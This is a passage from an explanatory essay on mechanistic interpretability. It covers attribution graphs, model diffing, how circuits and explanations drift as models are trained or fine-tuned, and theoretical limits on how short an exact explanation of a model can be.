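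To study one prompt closely, the researchers add an error term at each layer and token, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong there. They also copy the attention shares and rescaling factors from the original model's run. The result matches the original exactly but, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, only on that input. With those quantities frozen, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

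A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source feature's activation and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to the target. Suppose "Texas" has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, "capital" has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.4, and an error term adds 0.3. Then "Texas" contributes 2 and "capital" contributes 1.2, so the total input to "say Austin" is 2 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 3.5. An attribution graph is the network of all these effects, from the words of the prompt to the answer.

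The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues scale the connections into each node so that they add up to 1, then multiply them along each path. If Dallas supplies 60% of the input to "Texas" and "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to "say Austin", that path accounts for 30% of the input to "say Austin". They add up the paths of every length from each node to the answer to get the node's influence, then remove the least influential nodes and connections. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections, and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

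The researchers also varied how much they pruned the graph for a prompt that asks for an acronym. The completeness score below is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from error terms or pruned nodes.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Twenty-seven nodes account for more than half of the computation, but raising the score from 0.58 to 0.87 takes almost nine times as many. The optimistic claim was that people can explain a conclusion because it involves only a few parts. This small conclusion does have a short explanation, but a fairly complete one is much longer.

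### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sorted the features into groups by hand and found two main routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated "say a capital" features. Both routes raised the score for "Austin". There was also a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model combined two-step reasoning with something closer to memory.

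The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model stopped naming capitals.

The experimenters then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", so the parts that find the capital must have been using the state that the experimenters had put in. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

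Arora and colleagues found much the same structure in Llama 3.1 8B, a different company's model, using neurons instead of transcoder features. Their automatic search returned 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They picked out 23 by hand that had especially meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups Lindsey and colleagues had found. Changing the strength of five of the groups changed the model's answer as expected, but changing the group labelled "state" did not. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

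These experiments give good evidence for the broad outline but much less for the details. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. When they tested individual features more systematically, a feature's influence in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing it on later features. The graph predicted effects one layer later fairly well, but its errors grew over many layers.

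### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of prompts. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. They say their most consistent finding was massive complexity, even in simple contexts. When the method succeeded, a trained person could often spot the main mechanisms within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two, not counting follow-up experiments.

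Many of the failures involved attention. In one case, the model correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph showed that it answered "B" because a "B" appeared earlier in the text. This was true but unhelpful, because the method held the attention patterns fixed and so could not show how the attention heads selected that option. In another case, the model refused a request for malicious software that someone had disguised with odd spelling and capital letters. The researchers could not trace where the refusal came from because almost every node on the disguised words was an error term.

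Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity affects the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Jordan therefore requires finding the suppressed features among the tens of millions that are inactive on any prompt. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

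Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly solved the attention problem. In the multiple-choice question, they found that the heads attended to tokens carrying a "correct answer" feature. They confirmed this by suppressing the feature on option B and adding it to another option, which changed the model's choice. Their method explains a head's attention scores but does not automatically show why other tokens scored lower. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, presented at a 2026 conference, traces the causes of attention from a single run of the model, without a replacement model.

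Other work has made tracing easier and extended it to more kinds of models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for tracing models whose weights are public. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates part of the slow work of sorting features into groups. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that takes in images and text, which brings it closer to the models that run robots. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to an image generator, although each graph explains only one feature at one place and one step of the process, rather than a whole image.

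Coverage has improved more slowly. *Cross-Layer TopK*, published in November 2026, introduces a way to train transcoders and tests it on 100 prompts. The completeness score was 0.902, compared with 0.894 for a standard way of choosing active features. A stricter score, which counts only influence that people can trace all the way back to the prompt, rose from 0.577 to 0.617. About 38% of the influence therefore still passes through error terms.

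### A format that many parts share

The Sacramento result suggests that the part that finds capitals works on whichever U.S. state it receives. If many parts are interchangeable in this way, a general account of how they combine could be much shorter than a list of the combinations.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports stronger evidence of this kind. The researchers used a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ it computes

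J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)]

J(ℓ) is the average effect that a small change to the running sum at layer ℓ has on the final running sum, at the same token and later ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages this effect over a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ), and then by the model's output table, gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce at some point.

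For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider" partway through the model. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They also asked for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, making the same swap from "France" to "China" each time. The model answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. One swap could not have changed all four answers if the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

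Many more components read from and write to these patterns than do so with ordinary patterns, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the network. When the patterns were removed, the model still wrote fluently and looked up facts in a passage about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

This regularity in how the model combines parts is real, and it appears in tasks that require combining them in new ways, but it covers only part of what the model does. The shared patterns hold a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these patterns while the model read a Spanish passage, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. The lens also finds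 only concepts that correspond to a single token, although the paper describes extensions for longer phrases.

### How many interactions matter

To put a number on an interaction, let f(S) be the score of an answer when only the parts in the set S are working. The interaction between parts A and B is

I(A, B) = f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

For the breakable cup near the edge in the previous section, this gives 9 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 4. For a set S of any size, the formula is

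I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) f(T), summed over every subset T of S

where |S| is the number of parts in S. Three parts require eight measurements and twenty require more than a million, so nobody can simply measure all the interactions in a large model.

In attention, the mathematics rules many of them out. Kamath and colleagues use the fact that a head's score for a pair of tokens comes from multiplying the two tokens' activations together. Written in terms of features, and leaving out fixed terms and errors, the score is

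score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the strengths of the features at the two tokens, uᵢ and vⱼ are their directions, and W is a table of weights belonging to the head. Removing either feature of a pair removes the whole term, so each term is exactly the interaction between two features. As long as the rescaling stays fixed, the score contains no interactions among three or more features. Those arise afterwards, when the head turns scores into shares and later layers build on the result.

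If 200 features are active at each token, a head's score still has 40,000 such terms. Kamath and colleagues rank them by size and read the largest. In a passage about an "Aunt Mary Sue", the model had to produce "Sue" after a second "Aunt Mary". Features for "Mary" interacted with features for "the token after Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles interacted with each other. Interactions between the "Mary" group and the aunt-and-uncle group were weak. The researchers call this picture "a dramatic oversimplification" because other pairs also contributed.

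Arora and colleagues studied how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They let a chosen set of neurons run normally, held the rest at their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of it. They then took the 1,000 most important neurons and removed the weakest connections between them. Keeping about 100,000 connections, which they report as 10% of the candidates, preserved more than 80% of the preference.

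These counts cover connections, not interactions in the strict sense, because the researchers froze the nonlinear steps to compute them, but the counts still bear on the pessimistic claim. Most parts and connections hardly matter for this task, much as Simon would have expected. Yet reading 100,000 connections at one per second would take 28 hours, even though the task involves a grammar rule that a child knows. Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They hope to solve this by grouping neurons and describing the groups automatically.

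### When other parts take over

The most natural way to find out what a part of a language model does is to remove it and see what changes. This can give the wrong answer because other parts sometimes take over the removed part's function, which is called self-repair. Later layers compute their contributions from the running sum, so removing an earlier contribution changes what they add, and that change may happen to make up for the loss.

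Suppose head A adds 3 to the score of "Austin" while head B, in a later layer, adds nothing. If A is removed, B becomes active and adds 2.5. An experimenter who removes only A sees the score fall from 3 to 2.5 and concludes that A supplied a sixth of the score, although A supplied all of it in the normal run. Removing only B changes nothing, so B looks irrelevant. Removing both brings the score to zero. In the formula above, the interaction is 3 − 3 − 2.5 + 0 = −2.5, and a large negative interaction like this suggests that parts can substitute for each other.

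Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a passage that mentions an Aunt Sally and tried to stop it from repeating "Sally" after a second "Aunt". They had to change what roughly 3% to 10% of all the attention heads were responding to. When they froze the attention of every other head so that none could compensate, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect self-repair, in which some parts of a model compensate for changes to others, but left a closer study for later.

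Another possible source of self-repair is a kind of feature that Lindsey and colleagues often saw in late layers, which lowers a token's score when that token is likely. One of them lowers the score of "Austin". If this feature weakens whenever the support for "Austin" weakens, removing part of the support will also make the feature lower the score less, and the measured effect will be too small.

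Experimenters can work around this problem by freezing later parts at their normal values, removing suspected substitutes together, or testing whether a part is sufficient as well as whether it is necessary. In the example with two heads, head A scores 0.17 for necessity but 1.0 for sufficiency. These methods help little when nobody knows which parts could act as substitutes. Self-repair also complicates the idea of a faithful explanation. It would be correct to say that the model answered "Austin" because of head A, even though the model would have given the same answer without that head.

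### Complete accounts or useful ones

Ameisen and colleagues want a map of readable units and readable connections that holds for every input, a goal they call their "North Star." They acknowledge that their graphs fall short because each one holds for only a single prompt. When they looked for connections that apply to every input, many of the strongest were between features that are never active together, so those connections have no effect in practice.

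Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from this ambition in 2025. In March, the team reported that sparse autoencoders had done poorly at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. A simple classifier trained directly on the activations did better, and the team made autoencoder research a lower priority. In December, Neel Nanda and colleagues from the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends choosing concrete safety problems, using whatever method works, and measuring progress on tasks with a clear result.

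In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone can compress a model with a terabyte of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across the whole network that correspond to high-level behaviour.

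Their doubt is close to the pessimistic claim, and the same reply applies. How far a model can be compressed depends on how regular it is, not how large. The swaps of states and countries show that at least some of the combining mechanism is regular. The disappointing results with autoencoders count against only one way of dividing a network into parts, and Arora and colleagues have since got good results with ordinary neurons. But nobody has yet produced a complete account of even a small language model, so the defenders of the ambitious programme are relying on future progress.

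Lindsey and colleagues give a different reason for working from the bottom up. A classifier can only detect what someone has thought to look for, and they expect that guessing a model's mechanisms in advance will get harder as models grow more capable. Several of their findings surprised them. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" often become active before it begins the second line.

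The two camps overlap in practice. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs in a project hosted on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. In the project's introduction, Nanda, Lindsey and Tom McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology, which has been very useful without a complete account of any organism. Barez and colleagues treat "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability as two of six research orientations with different goals, assumptions and trade-offs, and offer a framework for choosing among them. One open problem they list is when mechanistic understanding is necessary at all.

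Whether people understand a model well enough depends partly on their purpose. A partial account can be enough to find a fault, repair it, or monitor the model for a known danger. Showing that a model has no hidden fault is much harder, because the fault could lie in whatever the account leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their own method finds nothing wrong with a model, that is only slight evidence that the model is safe.

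## What happens to an explanation when the parts change

The circuits in the previous section come from models whose weights stayed fixed while researchers studied them. If a robot keeps learning in someone's kitchen, its weights keep changing. Developers also keep changing language models, often by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. An explanation that was correct in March may therefore be wrong by June, and people may not notice because the robot still moves the cup as it did before.

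### A robot whose knowledge is a stack of predictions

Some researchers want to build a robot's knowledge entirely from predictions about what it will sense. Their basic unit is the general value function, a learned answer to a question of the form "if I behave this way, what will I perceive?" Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, calls these units forecasts. Each forecast specifies a way of behaving, including when it can start and when it stops. It also specifies a quantity c to add up at every step and a final quantity z to add at the end. The forecast for a situation s is the expected total:

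f(s) = E[c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ₋₁ + zₖ | s₀ = s]

For a forecast of the number of steps to the nearest wall, the behaviour is walking to the wall, c is 1 for each step, and z is 0. For a forecast of whether a basketball thrown from here will go in, c is always 0, and z is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, so the expected total is the probability of a hit.

The robot can learn these forecasts without anyone telling it the right answers. Suppose it forecasts 5 steps to the wall, takes one step, and then forecasts 3. The second forecast implies that the first should have been 1 + 3 = 4, so the learning procedure lowers the first slightly.

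A forecast can also be about another forecast, and Ring uses this to build knowledge in layers. His imaginary robot has a camera, whose pixels arrive in scrambled order, and a finger with a touch sensor that reads 0 or 1. The robot can roll forward or backward, turn 30 degrees left or right, and extend its finger.

| Layer | What the robot forecasts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whether it would touch something if it extended its finger now |
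| 2 | What layer 1 would forecast after one turn to the left or right |
| 3 | The same for twelve directions, like the numbers on a clock |
| 4 | Whether it could turn on the spot until it faced something it could touch |
| 5 | How many steps forward it would take to reach such a spot |
| 6 | The same for twelve directions |
| 7 | How far it could roll with something touchable at its side, which amounts to a wall |
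| 8 | How far away such a wall is |
| 9 | The distance to a wall in twelve directions |
| 10 | Whether there are walls on all four sides, as in a room, and how big the room is |
| 11 | Whether it is standing in a doorway |
| 12 | Which room it is in and how the rooms connect |

So even "kitchen" is ultimately an elaborate prediction about one touch sensor. Ring chose every forecast by hand, assumed a perfect learner, and left open how a robot could decide for itself what to predict. The thought experiment shows that knowledge could take this form, but not that a real robot could acquire it.

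Ring does not discuss changes to a low layer, but the definitions imply what would happen. Suppose the owner gives the robot a more sensitive finger that can detect a hanging curtain. Once the robot has relearned its forecasts, it can roll along the curtain with something touchable at its side, so layer 7 treats the curtain as a wall. Layer 10 may then classify half of a large room as a small room, though nobody has edited the definition of a wall or a room. If the robot explains that it turned back because the room was too small, its words are the same as before but refer to something else.

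Ring stresses that each layer depends on what the layers below it do, not on how they are built. If the robot relearned layer 1 with completely different weights but made the same forecasts, walls and rooms would keep their meaning. An explanation in terms of rooms should therefore survive any change that doesn't affect what the lower layers do.

### A fault that the usual measures miss

It can be hard to tell whether a part still does its job. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, built the bottom two layers of a similar stack in the video game Minecraft. Their agent moved around a walled pen and received 100 pixels of its view and a touch signal. They trained one version of the layer 1 forecast with the image as input and another with only a single constant input, so the second version forecast a touch only when the agent was already touching the wall.

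Each version then served as the target for forecasts about touching something to the left or right. These higher forecasts all had adequate inputs, but the ones that relied on the poor version were useless. The "left" forecast still indicated a wall while the agent was turning away from it. Yet the poor version of layer 1 scored better than the good one on a standard measure of error, and the scores of the higher forecasts differed only slightly. The measure tracks how close a forecast is to the best it can do with its inputs, and a forecast with almost no input can easily get close.

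In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019) had already found a similar problem in data from a person operating a robotic arm. A forecast that just followed the elbow's angle had a smaller error than one that rose before the elbow moved, although only the second was a prediction.

In the Minecraft experiment, the fault did show up inside the learning process. The adjustments to the higher forecasts shrank over time when those forecasts relied on the good version of the low layer, but their size never stabilized with the poor one. The experiment compared two separately trained stacks, so it shows how a bad low layer damages the layers above it, but not how often a working layer goes bad.

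### Attention heads that swap jobs

Language models offer a way to test whether the function of a part survives when the part itself changes. Earlier studies of how mechanisms develop had mostly used toy models or models unlike today's chatbots. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, carried out the first systematic test on models of the usual kind. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved 154 versions of each one during training on 300 billion tokens. The researchers looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, on four tasks:

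| Task | Example | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the recipient | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" |
| Matching a pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" |
| Picking a later year | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" |

For each saved version, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. To test a circuit, they replaced the activations outside it with those from a misleading sentence, such as one in which Mary gives the drink.

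The heads in these circuits did not keep the same functions throughout training. In the model with 160 million weights, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, so it did this for less than a tenth of the training run. Another head produced the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this ability towards the end of training, just as a head in a later layer was gaining it. The model's performance stayed roughly the same throughout. Tigges and colleagues suspect that self-repair helps to explain this.

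To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, they first worked out how the fully trained model solves the problem about John and Mary. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this information to steer the name-copying heads away from "John", so those heads copy "Mary". Another group lowers the score of the repeated name.

The researchers then measured how much of each step's effect came from the heads they thought were responsible for it. They disabled those heads and divided the effect by that of disabling every head that could have contributed. If the first change lowers the score for "Mary" by 3 points and the second lowers it by 4, the result is 75%. They repeated these measurements on earlier versions of the model and on models with up to 2.8 billion weights. The results were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that copy or suppress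 names. They did not shift suddenly when individual heads changed function.

An explanation such as "this head copies the name" would therefore have gone out of date quickly, while a description of the three steps would have stayed accurate from the time the circuit formed until the end of training. Circuit size was a poor guide to whether the algorithm had changed, because it sometimes fluctuated a great deal within a single model while the algorithm stayed the same. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. They also kept more of the same components from one saved version to the next, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who studies large systems.

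It is unclear how far this result extends. The researchers tested the algorithm's stability on only one of the four tasks, and all four are easy enough for small models. They think it very possible that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, would show a different pattern. All the models also belong to one family. With a result of 50%, other mechanisms could also be involved. The researchers designed the measurements around the final algorithm, so they could have missed a method that the model used only temporarily.

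### Training the same model again

Training starts from random weights, so repeating it on the same data produces a different model. An explanation that held for only one of these models would be of little use after retraining. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared nine random starts for each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights. To study heads that attend to the previous token, he measured the average share of attention each head gave to that token across ten English stories.

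These heads appeared in every model after roughly 2 billion tokens of training. A single curve accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's share across all sizes, random starts and stages of training. Larger models developed them somewhat earlier and more strongly. But the heads' positions varied considerably, especially between models of different sizes. A head's position within a layer is arbitrary, because the heads in a layer are interchangeable when training begins.

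Trott measured where the heads attend, which does not establish what they do for the model. Attending to the previous token is also about the simplest thing a head can do, and it is useful for almost any text, so it would be surprising if some models lacked heads that do it. More specialised knowledge might well vary more between models.

Other experiments suggest that much of the outcome is settled early in training. Barez and colleagues describe a method in which researchers copy a partly trained model and continue training each copy with different random variation. Copies made early in training can end up with quite different solutions, while copies made later tend to end up so similar that any blend of their weights works about as well as either copy. This suggests that an explanation will be more stable once a model is well into its training, although two models that blend well may still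 work differently inside.

### How features form and drift

The features that researchers find in activations also change during training. According to the studies that Barez and colleagues review, features for individual tokens and other surface patterns form before features for abstract meanings, including ones shared between languages. A feature's direction often keeps drifting for a while after its meaning has stabilized.

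This drift can break the tools that read features. Suppose a feature starts as the direction (1, 0) in two neurons, and a tool measures activity along that direction. When the feature is fully active, the tool reads 1. If the feature drifts to (0.8, 0.6), the tool reads 0.8, and if it drifts to (0, 1), the tool reads 0, although the model still represents the same thing. To track features, some researchers train a sparse autoencoder for each saved version of a model, starting from the previous version's autoencoder.

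Sometimes the function changes too. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it. In some models, they turn into a different type of head later in training, and this new type becomes the main way the models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Small models trained on artificial data can develop the ability to learn from the prompt and then come to rely on memorised answers instead, while their training error is still falling. An explanation of what the parts do would fail in these cases, so algorithms don't always stay stable as the one Tigges and colleagues found did.

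A mechanism can also change long before behaviour does. When researchers trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, the networks soon memorised the training examples but failed on new ones for a long time, then suddenly succeeded. Researchers worked out the general method these networks eventually used, looked for it in earlier versions, and found that it had been growing gradually all along. Someone who checked only the networks' answers would have seen no reason to update the explanation. Barez and colleagues caution that this setting differs from ordinary language-model training in many ways, so the numbers may not carry over.

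### Explaining only the difference

Fine-tuning probably changes a model less than the original training did. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier evidence that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities the model already has, strengthening existing circuits and giving some components more weight, often in the later layers. Minder and colleagues add that conclusive evidence is still lacking.

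If the changes are small, engineers might not have to explain the new version from scratch. Model diffing is an attempt to describe only what differs between two models. One method uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one shared list of features. Minder and colleagues applied it to Google's Gemma 2 2B, comparing the base model with the version fine-tuned for chat:

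1. They ran both models on the same text and recorded the activations in a middle layer.
2. They trained the crosscoder to rebuild both sets of activations. Each feature j has one strength, fⱼ, but a separate direction for each model:

   base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + b(base)

   chat ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + b(chat)

3. They compared the lengths of each feature's two directions, using the score

   Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖))

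4. They read the texts that activated the features with scores near 1, and labelled those features.
5. They added features to the base model's activations, and let the remaining layers of the chat model finish the computation.

If a feature's direction has length 2 in both models, its score is 0.5, which means the models share it. If the length is 2 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, the score is 1, and the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

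Many of the chat-only features were easy to interpret. One responded with a strength of 57 to the question "When were you scared?" but only 16 to "When are people scared?", so it seems to detect questions about the model itself. Another responded when a user stated something false. Several were connected with refusals. One of these responded strongly to a remark about disliking French people but not at all to a request for bomb-making instructions, while a different feature responded to requests for harmful instructions. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

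Minder and colleagues then tested whether these features affect behaviour. They ranked 3,176 features by their score and measured how far each half moved the next-token probabilities towards those of the normal chat model. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap and the other half only 6%. Using all of the crosscoder's features closed 78% of the gap there, but 59% over whole responses.

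These results come from an improved crosscoder. An earlier design made two kinds of error, and most of the features it classed as chat-only were also in the base model. Its training penalised the lengths of the directions, so if a feature mattered only a little in the base model, training could set its length there to zero even though this made the reconstruction slightly worse. Training could also split one shared concept into two features, one for each model, and the researchers found such pairs pointing in exactly the same direction. The improved design keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts and drops the penalty on length, which removed most of the false results.

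Over whole responses, the crosscoder's features contained no more of the difference between the models than the part of the activations it failed to rebuild. The method also cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. A direction that only rotated during fine-tuning can also look like a new feature, so Barez and colleagues recommend treating every apparently new feature as a hypothesis that needs further tests.

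*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different designs, which would help when a developer replaces a model instead of retraining it. For models whose weights are secret, Barez and colleagues describe using a language model to read many pairs of responses and propose differences in plain language. In many respects, this worked about as well as a method based on autoencoder features, but it describes only behaviour.

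Model diffing saves work only to the extent that people already understand the earlier version. For example, a diff might show that fine-tuning added a feature for stereotypes, but that feature could lead to a refusal through hundreds of older parts that nobody has explained.

### Agents that rewrite their own parts

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running programs. Some agents can change themselves while in use. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) distinguishes four things they can change: their workflow, their skills and tools, the model's weights, and their memory. In all four cases, agents often lost some of their old abilities as they gained new ones. Techniques for protecting old abilities substantially reduced the losses.

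The parts that an agent writes for itself may not last either. *TimeSage-EV* (2026) tested agents on analysing data that changes over time, including one that could save reusable skills. The skills improved its performance, especially on harder problems, and cut its token use by 18%. But the agent created and reused skills mostly in the early periods, so a description of how it worked based on those skills would have become steadily less accurate.

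*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes a way to track such changes. Agents make decisions in a market over five learning episodes and update their memories or skills after each one. At every checkpoint, the researchers copy what the agent has stored and test the copy on episodes the agent has not seen. They do this to see whether learned rules survive later updates and whether the agent adapts when a rule becomes outdated.

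All three studies concern what agents can do, so they provide only indirect evidence about explanations. If an agent loses a skill, any explanation that relies on that skill no longer describes the agent. Even if the agent keeps the skill, the explanation may be out of date, because the agent may now perform it differently, as the Pythia models did when their heads swapped functions.

Changes to an agent can be easier to see than changes to a neural network, because agents often store memories and skills as text or program code, and an engineer can compare versions line by line. It is harder to know what difference a changed line makes. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes the link between changes in an agent's memory and its reasoning as "poorly understood". For example, a kitchen robot might add "cups near the edge can fall" to its notes and still move cups for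 some other reason.

Saved copies are also needed to test explanations of past actions. If the robot moved a cup in March because its "near the edge" feature was active, that explanation is still true in June, however much the robot has changed. But to test it by suppressing the feature, people need the weights, memory and camera images from March. Without those copies, they have to take the explanation on trust.

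### Which explanations last

The more closely an explanation is tied to a particular component or direction, the sooner it tends to go out of date. A description of what the parts do for each other can last much longer, as it did for the problem about John and Mary. A system's learning rule may not change at all. Ring's robot learns about touch and rooms in the same way, so one short description of how it learns covers all twelve layers, but contains nothing about any particular kitchen.

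The longer-lasting explanations are also less specific, and engineers sometimes need the details. To stop a model from copying names, they have to know which heads are doing it now. A description of the function helps them find those heads because it tells them what to test for. Tigges and colleagues had to work out the algorithm only once, and could then apply the same measurements to successive saved versions of the model.

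The premise that the parts keep changing therefore supports the pessimistic claim less than it first seems to. When parts change but their functions stay the same, people can keep an explanation up to date by repeating known tests, which is a matter of effort. When the functions themselves change, as with the induction heads, the old tests can at best show that the explanation no longer fits, and someone has to work out a new one. The main question left open by the experiments on Pythia is how often functions change in large models on difficult tasks.

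## What has been proved about the limits of explanation

Experiments on particular models cannot settle whether some capable systems are impossible to explain. Computer scientists have proved limits on how short an exact explanation can be and on how quickly anyone can find one. Other writers have argued, less successfully, that theorems from logic show people will never understand advanced AI.

### How short an exact explanation can be

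The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A list of a million coin flips almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the list itself. For a model f, the complexity K(f) is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as f on every input. Switching to another programming language changes K(f) by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

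Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function g that people can use in place of the model. His "complexity gap theorem" is that if

K(g) < K(f) − c

then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x. The constant c depends only on the choice of programming language. To prove this, suppose that g matched f on every input. The shortest program for g would then also be a program for f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g). But the theorem starts from a g that is simpler than f, so the two must differ somewhere.

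This follows almost directly from the definition and establishes very little. The explanation has to be wrong on at least one input, but it may be wrong only on an input that nobody will ever enter.

A model that reads 20 bits and answers yes or no has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, so a full table of its answers takes about a million bits. If coin flips decide the answers, all 2^1,048,576 possible tables are equally likely. Fewer than 2^1,048,566 programs are more than 10 bits shorter than the table, and each program produces at most one table. So fewer than one random table in a thousand has a description that saves more than 10 bits.

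A second model answers yes whenever the first bit is 1, except on 100 random inputs, where it gives the opposite answer. An exact description must include both the rule and the exceptions, and listing the exceptions takes about 1,500 bits in an efficient code. The rule alone is far shorter, so by the theorem it must be wrong on some inputs. Its only errors are the 100 exceptions, so it is right on more than 99.99% of all inputs.

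The theorem applies to both models, but only the first has no useful short explanation. For nearly all random tables, no explanation of 1,000 bits is right on more than 52% of inputs, while always answering yes is right on about 50%. Rao makes the stronger claim that even an explanation almost as long as a random table will be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This can't be correct, because a program that stores 60% of the answers and guesses the rest is right about 80% of the time. His proof works only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.

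A trained model that does well on new inputs cannot be like the random table, in which the answers already seen do not help predict the others. But much of what a language model knows does resemble the 100 exceptions. No rule yields the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, so a complete account of the model's knowledge has to list it. Such a list could be enormous, but each item could still be easy to understand. The theorem also does not support Cheng's claim that the valuable capabilities are the unexplainable ones, because the exceptions may not be the valuable part of what a model knows.

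Rao calculates how long an explanation might have to be for a model whose output changes smoothly. Suppose each input is a number from 0 to 1, and the outputs at any two points in the space of inputs differ by no more than the distance between those points. An explanation can divide this space into small cubes and list one output for each. Keeping every error below 0.1 takes 64 cubes if there are two inputs, but about a trillion if there are ten. These counts are for one crude method that always works, and many smooth functions have much shorter explanations. Rao also states a minimum length for every smooth function, but a function with the same output everywhere is a counterexample.

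Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. If the random numbers and the arithmetic are repeatable, the training program and the rules are enough to reproduce every weight exactly. Together they are a very short description of the network, so the theorem excludes almost no explanations of it. But someone who read the training program would not learn why any particular move was good.

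### How hard it is to find an explanation

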